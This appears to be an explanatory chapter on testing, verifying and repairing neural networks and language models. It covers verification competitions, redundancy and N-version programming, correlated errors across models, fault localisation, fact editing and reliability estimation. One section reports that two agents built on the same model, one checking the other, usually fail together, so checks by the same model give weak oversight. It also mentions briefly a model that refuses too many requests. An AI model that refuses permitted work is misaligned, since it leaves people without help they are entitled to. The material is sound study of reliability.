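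A proof establishes only the property as written. For example, the network that classifies buildings by the sky might provably output "palace" for every small change to a photograph of a sunlit castle, even though the correct output is "castle".

### The scale that verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It produced 1,982 proofs and found 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems involved tiny text classifiers, and without those, its share was 91%. The table gives its results for some of the benchmarks.

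| Networks | Weights | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

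The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, but attention involves more complicated functions than VGG-16's max(0, x). Their designers had also removed the easy problems. Each pixel could change by only 1/255 of the full brightness range, and the verifiers had 100 seconds per problem. These transformers have two or three layers, so the results give little reason to expect proofs about whole language models soon.

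Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it loses some accuracy. One network trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the correct answer stable for 66.0% of them. For a network of the same type trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

With the text classifiers, it is almost possible to prove that paraphrases get the same answer. Their designers paraphrased sentences, including ones that ask a chatbot whether it is human, and used a language model to convert each paraphrase into a point with 30 coordinates. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier gave the same answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those points. The winning verifier found 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs don't cover the language model, a new paraphrase may fall outside the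 box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence.

### Checking the verifiers

Verifiers are programs and contain faults of their own, so the competition's organisers face an oracle problem too. They use a form of differential testing. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. A correct result earns the tool 10 points and an incorrect one loses it 150. Because of rounding, a counterexample close to the boundary may work in one program and fail in another. If the outputs miss the required values by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to reject another tool's proof.

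This procedure cannot expose a false proof if nobody finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation. Another tool, SobolBox, received credit for 204 proofs, although its developer describes such results as unsound because they rely on sampling.

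Problems with known answers help testers spot wrong outputs without a full specification. One competition benchmark translates 100 logic formulas into networks, and its designer knows in advance which 50 have a solution. The winning verifier got all 100 right, while a deliberately simple one received 14 penalties. The organisers eventually aim to require each proof in a form that a separate program can check.

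### How much a partial oracle can find

An oracle limits what any set of tests can achieve:

1. A test detects a failure only if the oracle rejects the output.
2. A partial oracle accepts some wrong outputs.
3. Those failures stay hidden, however many inputs the tester tries.

The share of failures detected is therefore the share that the tests trigger multiplied by the share of those that the oracle rejects. If tests trigger 90% of failures and the oracle rejects 27% of those, roughly the rate for the metamorphic relations, testing detects 24% of failures. Perfect test inputs would raise this only to 27%, because the oracle would still miss the rest, while doubling the oracle's rejection rate would raise it to 49%.

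Partial oracles find many real failures. If the 62% rate from the manual check held for all 99,099 violations, about 61,000 would be real, though many would share a cause. These failures are a good reason to use partial oracles, but they do not make a pass more informative. About a third of the tests that satisfied their relation had started from an answer that differed from the label.

A metamorphic violation also gives engineers little help in fixing the fault. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a failing test in ordinary software leads to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a metamorphic violation may lie in billions of weights.

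Cho and colleagues suggest using metamorphic tests to find suspicious inputs and then asking people to label those. This saves labelling effort, but nobody would check the inputs on which the network is consistently wrong, because those pass the tests. A tester who can get 1,000 labels should use some of them on inputs chosen at random from the whole set, including those that passed every automatic check.

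## Comparing copies of a network and independently built models

Another way to check an output without knowing the right answer is to compute it more than once. In replication, the same computation runs two or three times, usually on separate hardware. In diversity, separately designed systems perform the same task. If two results differ, engineers know that something may be wrong, but not which result to trust. With a third result, the system can take a majority vote and keep running despite one bad result.

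Running three copies of the same network on three chips will expose a bad chip, because its results will differ from those of the other two. But the copies share every learned fault and any mistake in the code that serves them. If the network labels buildings by the sky, all three copies will label a castle in sunshine a palace, and a majority vote will miss the error. A separately built network, as used in differential testing, might correctly label the building a castle.

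### Running the same computation twice

Duplicate execution checks for silent data corruption more thoroughly than a checksum, because an exact comparison catches even an error in the lowest fraction bit. But it doubles the computation, so TrainSDC repeats only the queries and keys. Xia and colleagues also describe SpareTrain, which duplicates the whole training computation but does some of the extra work while GPUs would otherwise be idle. It also uses activation checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them in the backward pass. Catching permanent faults reliably still requires a second chip.

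An exact comparison works only if healthy machines produce identical results, and with neural networks they often don't. The result of adding rounded numbers depends on the order in which they are added. In bfloat16, for example, the numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. If a chip adds 1 to 256, it rounds 257 to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If it adds the two 1s first, the total is 258. GPUs often keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these differences but does not remove them. When two candidates for a language model's next word have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

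In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributed differences in a language model's answers to the same request to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch varies with demand. The size affects how the processor divides up its sums, so the answer can change at a busy time even if nothing is faulty. A common explanation had been that a GPU's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. The Lab argued that this is not the main cause, because running a language model usually involves no addition whose order depends on which calculation finishes first (quoted in Willison, 2025).

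The Lab released code that keeps the calculation the same whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, a company that sells coding models, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs without such code and a complete match with it. It puts the overhead at about 34%, a rough guide because the figure probably depends on the model and the software. At that rate, checking every answer by exact comparison would take about 2.7 times the original computation, because the operator would run the model twice with the overhead each time.

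The less demanding option is to accept differences between copies up to a set tolerance, but as with checksums, this can miss faults with small effects. When Xia and colleagues repeated fault-free training runs of a model with 135 million weights, the losses differed by up to 0.009 at the same step and by up to 0.0005 at the end, so a fault with a smaller effect than these differences would look like ordinary variation.

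### Majority voting

If three versions each fail with probability p, and their failures are independent, a majority fails with probability

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, or 34 times lower than for one version. If half of each version's failures occur on inputs where all three fail, those inputs alone make the vote fail with probability 0.005. The other failures add less than 0.0001, so voting only halves the failure rate. If the versions share only a tenth of their failures, the vote still fails with probability 0.0012, four times as often as under independence.

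Adding versions does not solve this problem. If five versions each fail on 1% of inputs, independently, their majority vote fails about once in 100,000 inputs. If half of their failures are common to all five, the vote still fails about once in 200. Voting can also increase the error rate when the versions are poor. If three versions are each wrong 60% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

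It is reasonable to assume that chips that wear out separately fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a report on a NASA-led experiment, points out that the success of redundant hardware depends on this independence, and that the same does not necessarily hold for design faults.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

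N-version programming applies voting to software. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter compares their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

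Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. About 126 such joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, as calculated from the paper's test statistic.

Each common fault involved programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail after rounding. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

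Avižienis, the method's leading advocate, also helped write the definitions of fault, error and failure used in this field. He and several former students objected that the programming had been too casual, the problem too small and the acceptance tests too few. They expected a more disciplined process to remove most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They also argued that counting identical faults, as one of those experiments had done, was irrelevant because different faults can cause failures on the same input.

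Another objection was that when two programs fail in different ways, the voter has no majority, so the system produces no answer instead of a wrong one. Whether this is better depends on the use. Swedish State Railways set signals to red when two programs disagreed, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Knight and Leveson got the same results even when they applied the vote to each part of the output separately.

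Their reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, especially since the NASA experiment reached the same conclusion using a development method close to the critics' and with one of the critics taking part. Voting still reduced failures. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001, judging by the individual failure counts.

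*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Each of 23 models wrote the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with an expected 115. Taking the majority output of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

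Most groups were far from that average. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the others must have averaged about 416 failures each. A group can fail only on the 429 inputs where at least two programs failed, so these groups failed on nearly all of them. This suggests that many of the programs shared one fault or a few. Ron and colleagues trace many of the common failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson did not attribute theirs to the specification.

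### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% on the other (349 models). Random choices among the wrong options would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time, respectively.

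Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and scored each pair so that 0 means no more shared wrong answers than expected and 1 is the maximum. Average scores were about 0.14. This correction probably removes too much for anyone planning to combine models' answers by vote, because it treats a misconception common to all 38 models as chance agreement.

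In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question about Colombian law wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes alone don't show which one. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to the shared errors, although counting weak and strong models equally may also have lowered its accuracy.

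Correlations between numerical errors are harder to interpret. If three good forecasters all give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three are off by 70 percentage points without sharing a fault. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper compares these with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found weaker correlations, of at most 0.65, between the answer patterns of five models on 500 everyday calculations.

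Shared errors probably have several causes. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often on the larger leaderboard, and models from the same company 6.6 points more often. Some models are built from others. When a Llama model that reads images and the text model it was based on were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Companies may also train on much of the same text, but none of these studies varied the training data to test its effect.

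More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. They may be converging on the same misconceptions. Wrong labels could also explain part of the agreement, because two accurate models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly are counted as making the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues also found that shared errors led language models acting as judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company.

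Tieman and Markou looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They measured how much space was saved by compressing two models' answers to open-ended prompts together, after adjusting for how often each character occurred. The score for shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs by this measure to 0.086 for the least similar. It barely fell as the answers differed more in meaning. However, the compression measure was only weakly related to shared wrong answers, and they did not test whether choosing models this way improves a vote.

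### Agents built on the same model

Developers often have one AI agent check another, and both may run on the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two such agents fail together. The agents handled simulated retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code scored the results. The first agent always used Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights, and passed its work to the second. The researchers ran 6,000 tasks for each choice of second agent.

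| Second agent's model | First failed | Second failed | Both failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| A smaller model from the same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| A model from another company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using different models weakened this association, but using models from different companies did not consistently weaken it further, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Some joint failures may have occurred because the second agent received bad work from the first, but the pattern also appeared in two other set-ups, in which the agents worked separately.

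The tasks came from only six generators, so much of the association may reflect a few kinds of task that all these fairly small models find hard. A user would still be wrong to expect independent checks. Shared failures make the system less reliable than independence predicts if one success is enough, but more reliable if both agents have to succeed, as in this handoff. The two agents using the same model both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, compared with the 38.1% expected under independence.

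*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a small test in which models reported hazard codes for seven chemical substances. A vote among different models corrected 36 of 37 failures by single models. If two particular models had failed independently, both would have been expected to fail in about three runs, but this never happened. This is weak evidence that the models' failures are independent, because one model failed on only one substance and the other on three. If those failures had fallen on substances at random, the two models would have had no failed substance in common four times out of seven.

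## Finding where a fault lies and repairing it

When two copies of a network disagree, engineers know that something is wrong but not what to fix. Detection means establishing that a system has a fault, localisation means finding the part responsible, and repair means removing the fault.

In a circuit, tests at the pins narrow a fault down to a group of wires, and a technician usually replaces the whole chip. In a program, a developer finds the faulty statement and rewrites it. In a neural network, the method depends on the kind of fault. Engineers trace a physical fault to a chip, and a program fault to a line of code, a setting or a data set. For a learned fault, they can look for the weights that produce the wrong behaviour or the training examples that caused it, and then retrain the network or change some of its weights directly.

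### Tracing poor training to the program

Many mistakes in a training program cause no error message, only a network that learns badly. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) presents a tool that monitors the network during training. It records each layer's output before and after the activation function in the forward pass, and the gradients and weight changes in the backward pass. After each batch, it checks for symptoms such as an infinity or NaN, weights whose average and spread have stopped changing, or a loss that has begun to rise. It then reports the layer and the pass in which the symptom appeared.

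The team tried the tool on 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. It detected 34 of the faults and located 21. The best of three monitors built into Keras detected 32 and located none, so the tool's main improvement was in locating faults.

A symptom can appear some distance from its cause. In one of the team's examples, the tool located an error in the backward pass of the second layer, but the faults were an unsuitable loss function and two missing activation functions. The developer still had to work back from the error to these faults.

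Cao, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepFD*, tried to identify faults directly by treating diagnosis as a classification problem. Their tool records 20 quantities during training, such as the loss and the number of times it rises, and summarises each with eight statistics, giving 160 numbers per program. The team planted five common types of fault in hundreds of programs and trained three classifiers to recognise the type from these numbers. For a new program, the tool combines the classifiers' diagnoses and searches the code for the lines that set the suspect values.

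One test program was meant to learn "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, but its accuracy stayed at about 50%. Its learning rate and loss function were unsuitable, and it made too few passes through the data. DeepLocalize flagged the third layer but identified none of these faults. DeepFD identified all three and also flagged the activation functions as a possible fault. Across the whole collection of real faulty programs, DeepFD diagnosed 52% and located the faults in 42%, compared with at most 27% and 23% for earlier tools.

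*Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presents DEFault, a tool that also uses information about code structure and covers more types of fault. It detected about 94% of 52 real faulty programs and diagnosed about 63%. The detection rate is weak evidence on its own, because the collection contained no correct programs, so a tool that called every program faulty would score 100%. *Deep4ge* (2026) supports monitoring the whole training process. Across 14,227 training runs, summaries of how the measurements changed during training gave better detection and diagnosis than the measurements from the end of training.

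### Diagnosing programs the tool has not met before

These classifiers can score well without recognising faults. For example, if most of the faults planted in one program concern its layers, a classifier that recognises the program from its typical loss values can predict "layer" and usually be right.

Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, tested whether fault diagnosis works on programs absent from the training data, using 5,542 runs of 38 programs that contained planted faults. With DeepFD's and DEFault's measurements and the kind of classifier used in the original work, accuracy on four types of fault was above 0.65 when runs of the same program appeared in both the training and the test data. When every test program was new, accuracy fell to 0.32, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

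In another check, Jahan shuffled the fault labels within each program so that they no longer matched the symptoms. A simpler classifier still scored 0.41 on six types of fault, compared with 0.47 with the true labels and 0.17 for guessing, so most of its apparent skill came from recognising programs. The faults were planted, and the gap might be a different size for real ones, but developers are unlikely to get the published diagnosis rates on programs not seen in training.

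Detecting a severe breakdown was easier on new programs. Of the runs whose loss exploded, 96% did so during the first pass through the data. Jahan also measured the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradients change as the weights change. Adding this measurement raised the probability that an unstable run received a higher risk score than a stable one from 0.918 to 0.977, although the margins of error overlap.

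### Faults with more than one correct repair

Developers can often restore a network's accuracy in several ways, so a tool may be right even when its suggested repair differs from the known one. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* accounted for this when it compared tools on 22 faults, 13 planted and nine real. The researchers searched for other changes that worked at least as well as the known repair, then scored each tool against the repair closest to its suggestion. Recall is the share of the listed faults that a tool found.

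| Tool | Recall, known repair only | Recall, alternatives included |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint, which applies fixed rules to the code | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT, which combines rules with monitoring | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis, a successor to DeepLocalize | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

GPT-4 did best by a wide margin. It found every planted fault and, with alternatives included, 79% of the real ones. But it gave about 6.5 suggestions per program, and fewer than half of the fault types it named were correct, even with alternatives included. Some of the real programs and their repairs may also have been in its training text, which would make the test easier than diagnosing a new program.

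Tools that attempt repairs did less well. Trying settings at random often beat AutoTrainer, the most advanced repair tool from software engineering in the comparison.

### Ranking the parts of a trained network

Other tools examine the trained network and rank its suspect parts. Cao and colleagues warn that adjusting suspect neurons can hide a fault in the training program, and that the fault will then affect the next network the program trains.

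One ranking method borrowed from programming marks a statement as suspect if failing tests run it more often than passing tests do. Applied to a network, the method treats an active neuron like a statement that ran. Hashemifar and colleagues rank whole pathways through the layers instead of single neurons, then generate inputs that strongly activate the suspect pathways. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault, which ranks single neurons. These rates suggest that the suspect parts strongly influence the network's answers. They are weaker evidence that those parts caused the network's original mistakes, since activating healthy neurons to unusual levels could also change an answer.

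A second method uses mutants. Changing a faulty part should sometimes make a failing test pass, while changing a correct part should mostly break tests that passed. One version scores each part as

suspicion = average over its mutants of (share of failing tests fixed − α × share of passing tests broken)

For example, the fare function has tests at ages 8, 30, 65 and 70, and only the test at 65 fails. The constant α balances the two shares, and the method's rule sets it to 1.5 here.

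| Part | Change | Failing tests fixed | Passing tests broken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | "> 65" becomes ">= 65" | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 |
| Condition | "or" becomes "and" | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 | −1 |
| Halving | "/ 2" becomes "* 2" | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 | −1 |

The condition averages 0 and the halving −1, so the condition ranks first, which is correct.

In *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues (2023) apply the method to layers, using 79 kinds of change, such as halving a neuron's weights. They ranked the faulty layer first for 53 of 109 faults from Stack Overflow, while DeepDiagnosis detected 30. Testing a random half of the mutants took half the time and still located 49. Some of this success could be luck, because in a network with two layers, a random ranking puts the faulty one first half the time. The faults were also design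 mistakes, such as a wrong activation function, which belong to a particular layer by definition, whereas a network that judges buildings by the sky may have no badly designed layer.

### Features that share neurons

Training does not keep different features in separate neurons. A feature is spread across many neurons, and each neuron helps represent several features, an overlap that Gorton and Lewis call superposition.

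Suppose two neurons, which can have negative outputs, represent three features of a photograph.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 1 | 0 |
| Battlements | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Columns | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer measures a feature by multiplying each neuron's output by that neuron's number in the feature's row, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with 0. For a photograph of battlements under cloud, the neurons output −0.5 and 0.87. The reading for battlements is 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1, and the other two readings are 0. Two neurons can therefore represent three features, although the readings interfere when several features appear together.

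Suppose this network wrongly treats a clear sky as evidence for "palace". Silencing neuron 1 removes the sky reading, but it also lowers the reading for battlements under cloud from 1 to 0.76, so the network may start to misclassify castles that it used to get right. A better repair is to remove the connection from the sky reading to the "palace" score, which leaves the other readings unchanged. An engineer can find that connection only because the table lists what each combination of neurons represents, and real networks don't come with such a table.

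### Locating and editing a fact

Researchers have tried to find where language models store individual facts, such as the city in which the Eiffel Tower stands. In a method called causal tracing, they run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and record its internal values. They run it again with noise added to the name of the tower, which makes "Paris" much less likely. Then they restore the recorded values one place at a time. If restoring one layer makes "Paris" likely again, they infer that the layer is important for the fact. Earlier researchers had concluded from such results that facts are stored in the feed-forward layers near the middle of the model, between its attention layers.

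*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing where a model stores a fact did not show which layer would be best to edit when the fact is wrong. Researchers could replace a fact by editing weights outside the location that tracing indicated. The paper also tested other kinds of edit, including erasing and amplifying facts. For one kind, tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

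One possible explanation is that tracing and editing measure different things. Restoring a value shows that information about the tower passes through a layer. An edit only has to change the final answer, and a later layer can override what an earlier one supplies.

For the same reason, a successful edit does not prove that the fault was in the edited place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines this problem. In the example with the sky, adding a large constant to the "castle" score would correct the answer for a sunlit castle, although that constant had nothing to do with the mistake. It would also make the network label many palaces as castles. A useful control is to make equally strong edits at randomly chosen places. If those work as well, the success of the original edit is little evidence of where the fault lies.

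### Side effects of a repair

A regression is a failure on something that worked before the repair. The risk of a regression depends on how much the repair changes and how much else relies on the changed part.

| Repair | What it changes | Regressions to test for |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a chip | The hardware | Slightly different rounding, if the new chip is another model |
| Patching a line of code | Every run that reaches the line | Failures in code that relied on the old behaviour |
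| Retraining from the start | Every weight | New mistakes anywhere, even if average accuracy rises |
| Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) | Often every weight, usually by a little | Loss of abilities that the new examples don't use |
| Editing selected weights | A small part of the network | Changes in other features that share those weights |

As with mutants, average accuracy can hide new failures, since a repair may correct 150 answers but introduce errors in 100 others that users relied on. Repairs make a network more reliable over time only if they remove more failures than they add.

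Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a regression in April 2026 that came from a new instruction in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 tended to give long answers, and engineers tried to shorten them with several methods, including model training and this instruction. The instruction limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Several weeks of tests before the release showed no regression. After the release, engineers investigating complaints removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it.

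### Three faults behind Claude's worse answers

In August 2025 a growing number of users complained about the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the servers shared their work made it worse, and two days later it affected 16% in the worst hour.
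- From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to characters that did not belong in the answer. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters.
- In late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the TPU. The model's most probable next word sometimes disappeared from the choices.

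A repair exposed the third fault. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that the most probable word sometimes went missing, and had added a workaround. The word went missing because two parts of the calculation used number formats that round differently, so they could identify different words as the most likely. For example, probabilities of 0.400 and 0.401 are different in a 32-bit format, but both become about 0.4004 in bfloat16. In August, engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable words, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

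All three were program faults, although stray Thai characters could also suggest a damaged chip or bad training data. The second and third faults did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms, which is hard to explain by a defect in the learned weights. Undoing the change of 25 August stopped the stray characters, which it would not have done if worn hardware were the cause. For the third fault, engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the wrong result on TPUs and gave the right one on ordinary processors. The result also depended on batch size and on whether debugging tools were on. A damaged chip would more likely cause errors on one machine than errors that change with the software's settings.

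Anthropic's usual tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the test scores were noisy. For example, if misrouting a request lowered its chance of a good answer from 90% to 60%, then with 0.8% of requests affected, the overall score would fall by 0.24 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the score on 1,000 questions by about one point. The tests also did not run continuously on the servers that handled users' requests, so they could easily miss a routing error there.

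Users' reports prompted the investigation, but they were confusing at first because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated problems while others had none. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Anthropic undid the setting responsible for the stray characters on 2 September and began to deploy the routing repair on 4 September. It withdrew the new word-selection code from one model after another, including Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the fault on that model.

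### Whether a learned fault has a location

The difficulties with editing can suggest that a learned fault has no location at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. A learned behaviour depends on many weights.
2. Each of those weights also contributes to other behaviours.
3. Several different changes can remove the same behaviour.
4. Therefore, no particular part of the network is where the fault lies.

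The first two premises rule out a single faulty weight, but a fault can still have another kind of location. In the example with three features, the sky corresponds to a particular combination of neuron outputs, which researchers call a direction. The fault is the connection from that direction to the "palace" score. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study cited in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, makes a similar claim about real language models in its title. If a model refuses too many requests through one direction, engineers can target that direction, even though many weights produce it.

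A learned fault can also be traced to the training data. The researchers who taught a network to judge buildings by the sky know exactly which labels caused the fault, so they could correct those labels and retrain without identifying the weights responsible. Ma and colleagues likewise improved a network's reading of handwritten 5s by choosing training images to target that weakness. Tracing an unplanned fault to its examples is harder, since thousands of photographs may each contribute a little.

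The third premise would imply that ordinary faults have no location either, because they also have several repairs. A programmer could correct the fare function by changing its comparison or by adding a separate line for passengers aged 65, but nobody would conclude that its fault has no location. Some places in a language model are also better to edit than others. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that the choice of layer strongly affected how well its edits worked.

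Engineers often cannot find a small set of weights that they can change to repair a neural network without affecting its other behavior. A technician with a faulty chip can avoid such a search by installing a new chip that computes the same function. Engineers can replace a whole network by retraining it, but the retrained network computes a different function, so they have to test it again from the beginning.

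## Estimating how often a network will fail

Engineers have to decide whether a repaired or retrained network is good enough to use. Users mostly want to know how often it will fail, and engineers can't work that out from a count of its known faults, because one fault may cause a failure every day and another may never cause one.

### Reliability and accuracy

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Accuracy on a benchmark is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that the system gets right, and it does not account for how long the system runs or under what conditions.

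The length of time matters because a network that rarely fails on any one input can still be likely to fail over many inputs. Suppose a network reads 99.9% of addresses correctly and sorts 1,000 letters a day. If its failures are independent, it has a 0.999^1000, or 37%, chance of working for a day without a failure. Its chance of working for five days without one is 0.7%.

The conditions include the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the system will meet in use. For example, suppose the network that judges buildings by the sky fails on every sunlit castle and on 2% of other photographs. If sunlit castles appear in 1% of a benchmark's photographs, the network fails on about 3% of the benchmark. If they appear in 20% of the photographs that tourists send it in summer, it fails on about 22% of those. The failure rate therefore depends on the inputs as well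 as the network.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the operational profile, checks every output, and finds no failure. If the network fails on a random input with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit for p, the tester looks for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

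n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a network passes all n tests, the tester can state with 95% confidence that its failure probability, p, is below 3/n. This means that if p were 3/n or higher, n tests would reveal a failure at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

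| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

If one of n tests fails, the upper limit on the failure probability rises to about 4.7/n, so 3,000 tests with one failure rule out only probabilities above about 1 in 630.

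### One failure in a billion

Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). By the same calculation, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes three billion failure-free hours. One system would have to run for about 342,000 years, or a thousand systems in parallel for about 342 years.

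*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) sets out this problem and considers whether redundancy avoids it. If three versions of a program fail independently, each about once in 55,000 runs, a majority vote fails about once in a billion. Showing that one version fails this rarely takes only about 164,000 tests. But the calculation assumes independence, which Knight and Leveson's experiment had already contradicted, and measuring such rare joint failures takes as much testing as measuring a one-in-a-billion failure rate for a single program.

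Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a tester should believe after a clean run. Suppose the failure rate is constant and the tester starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

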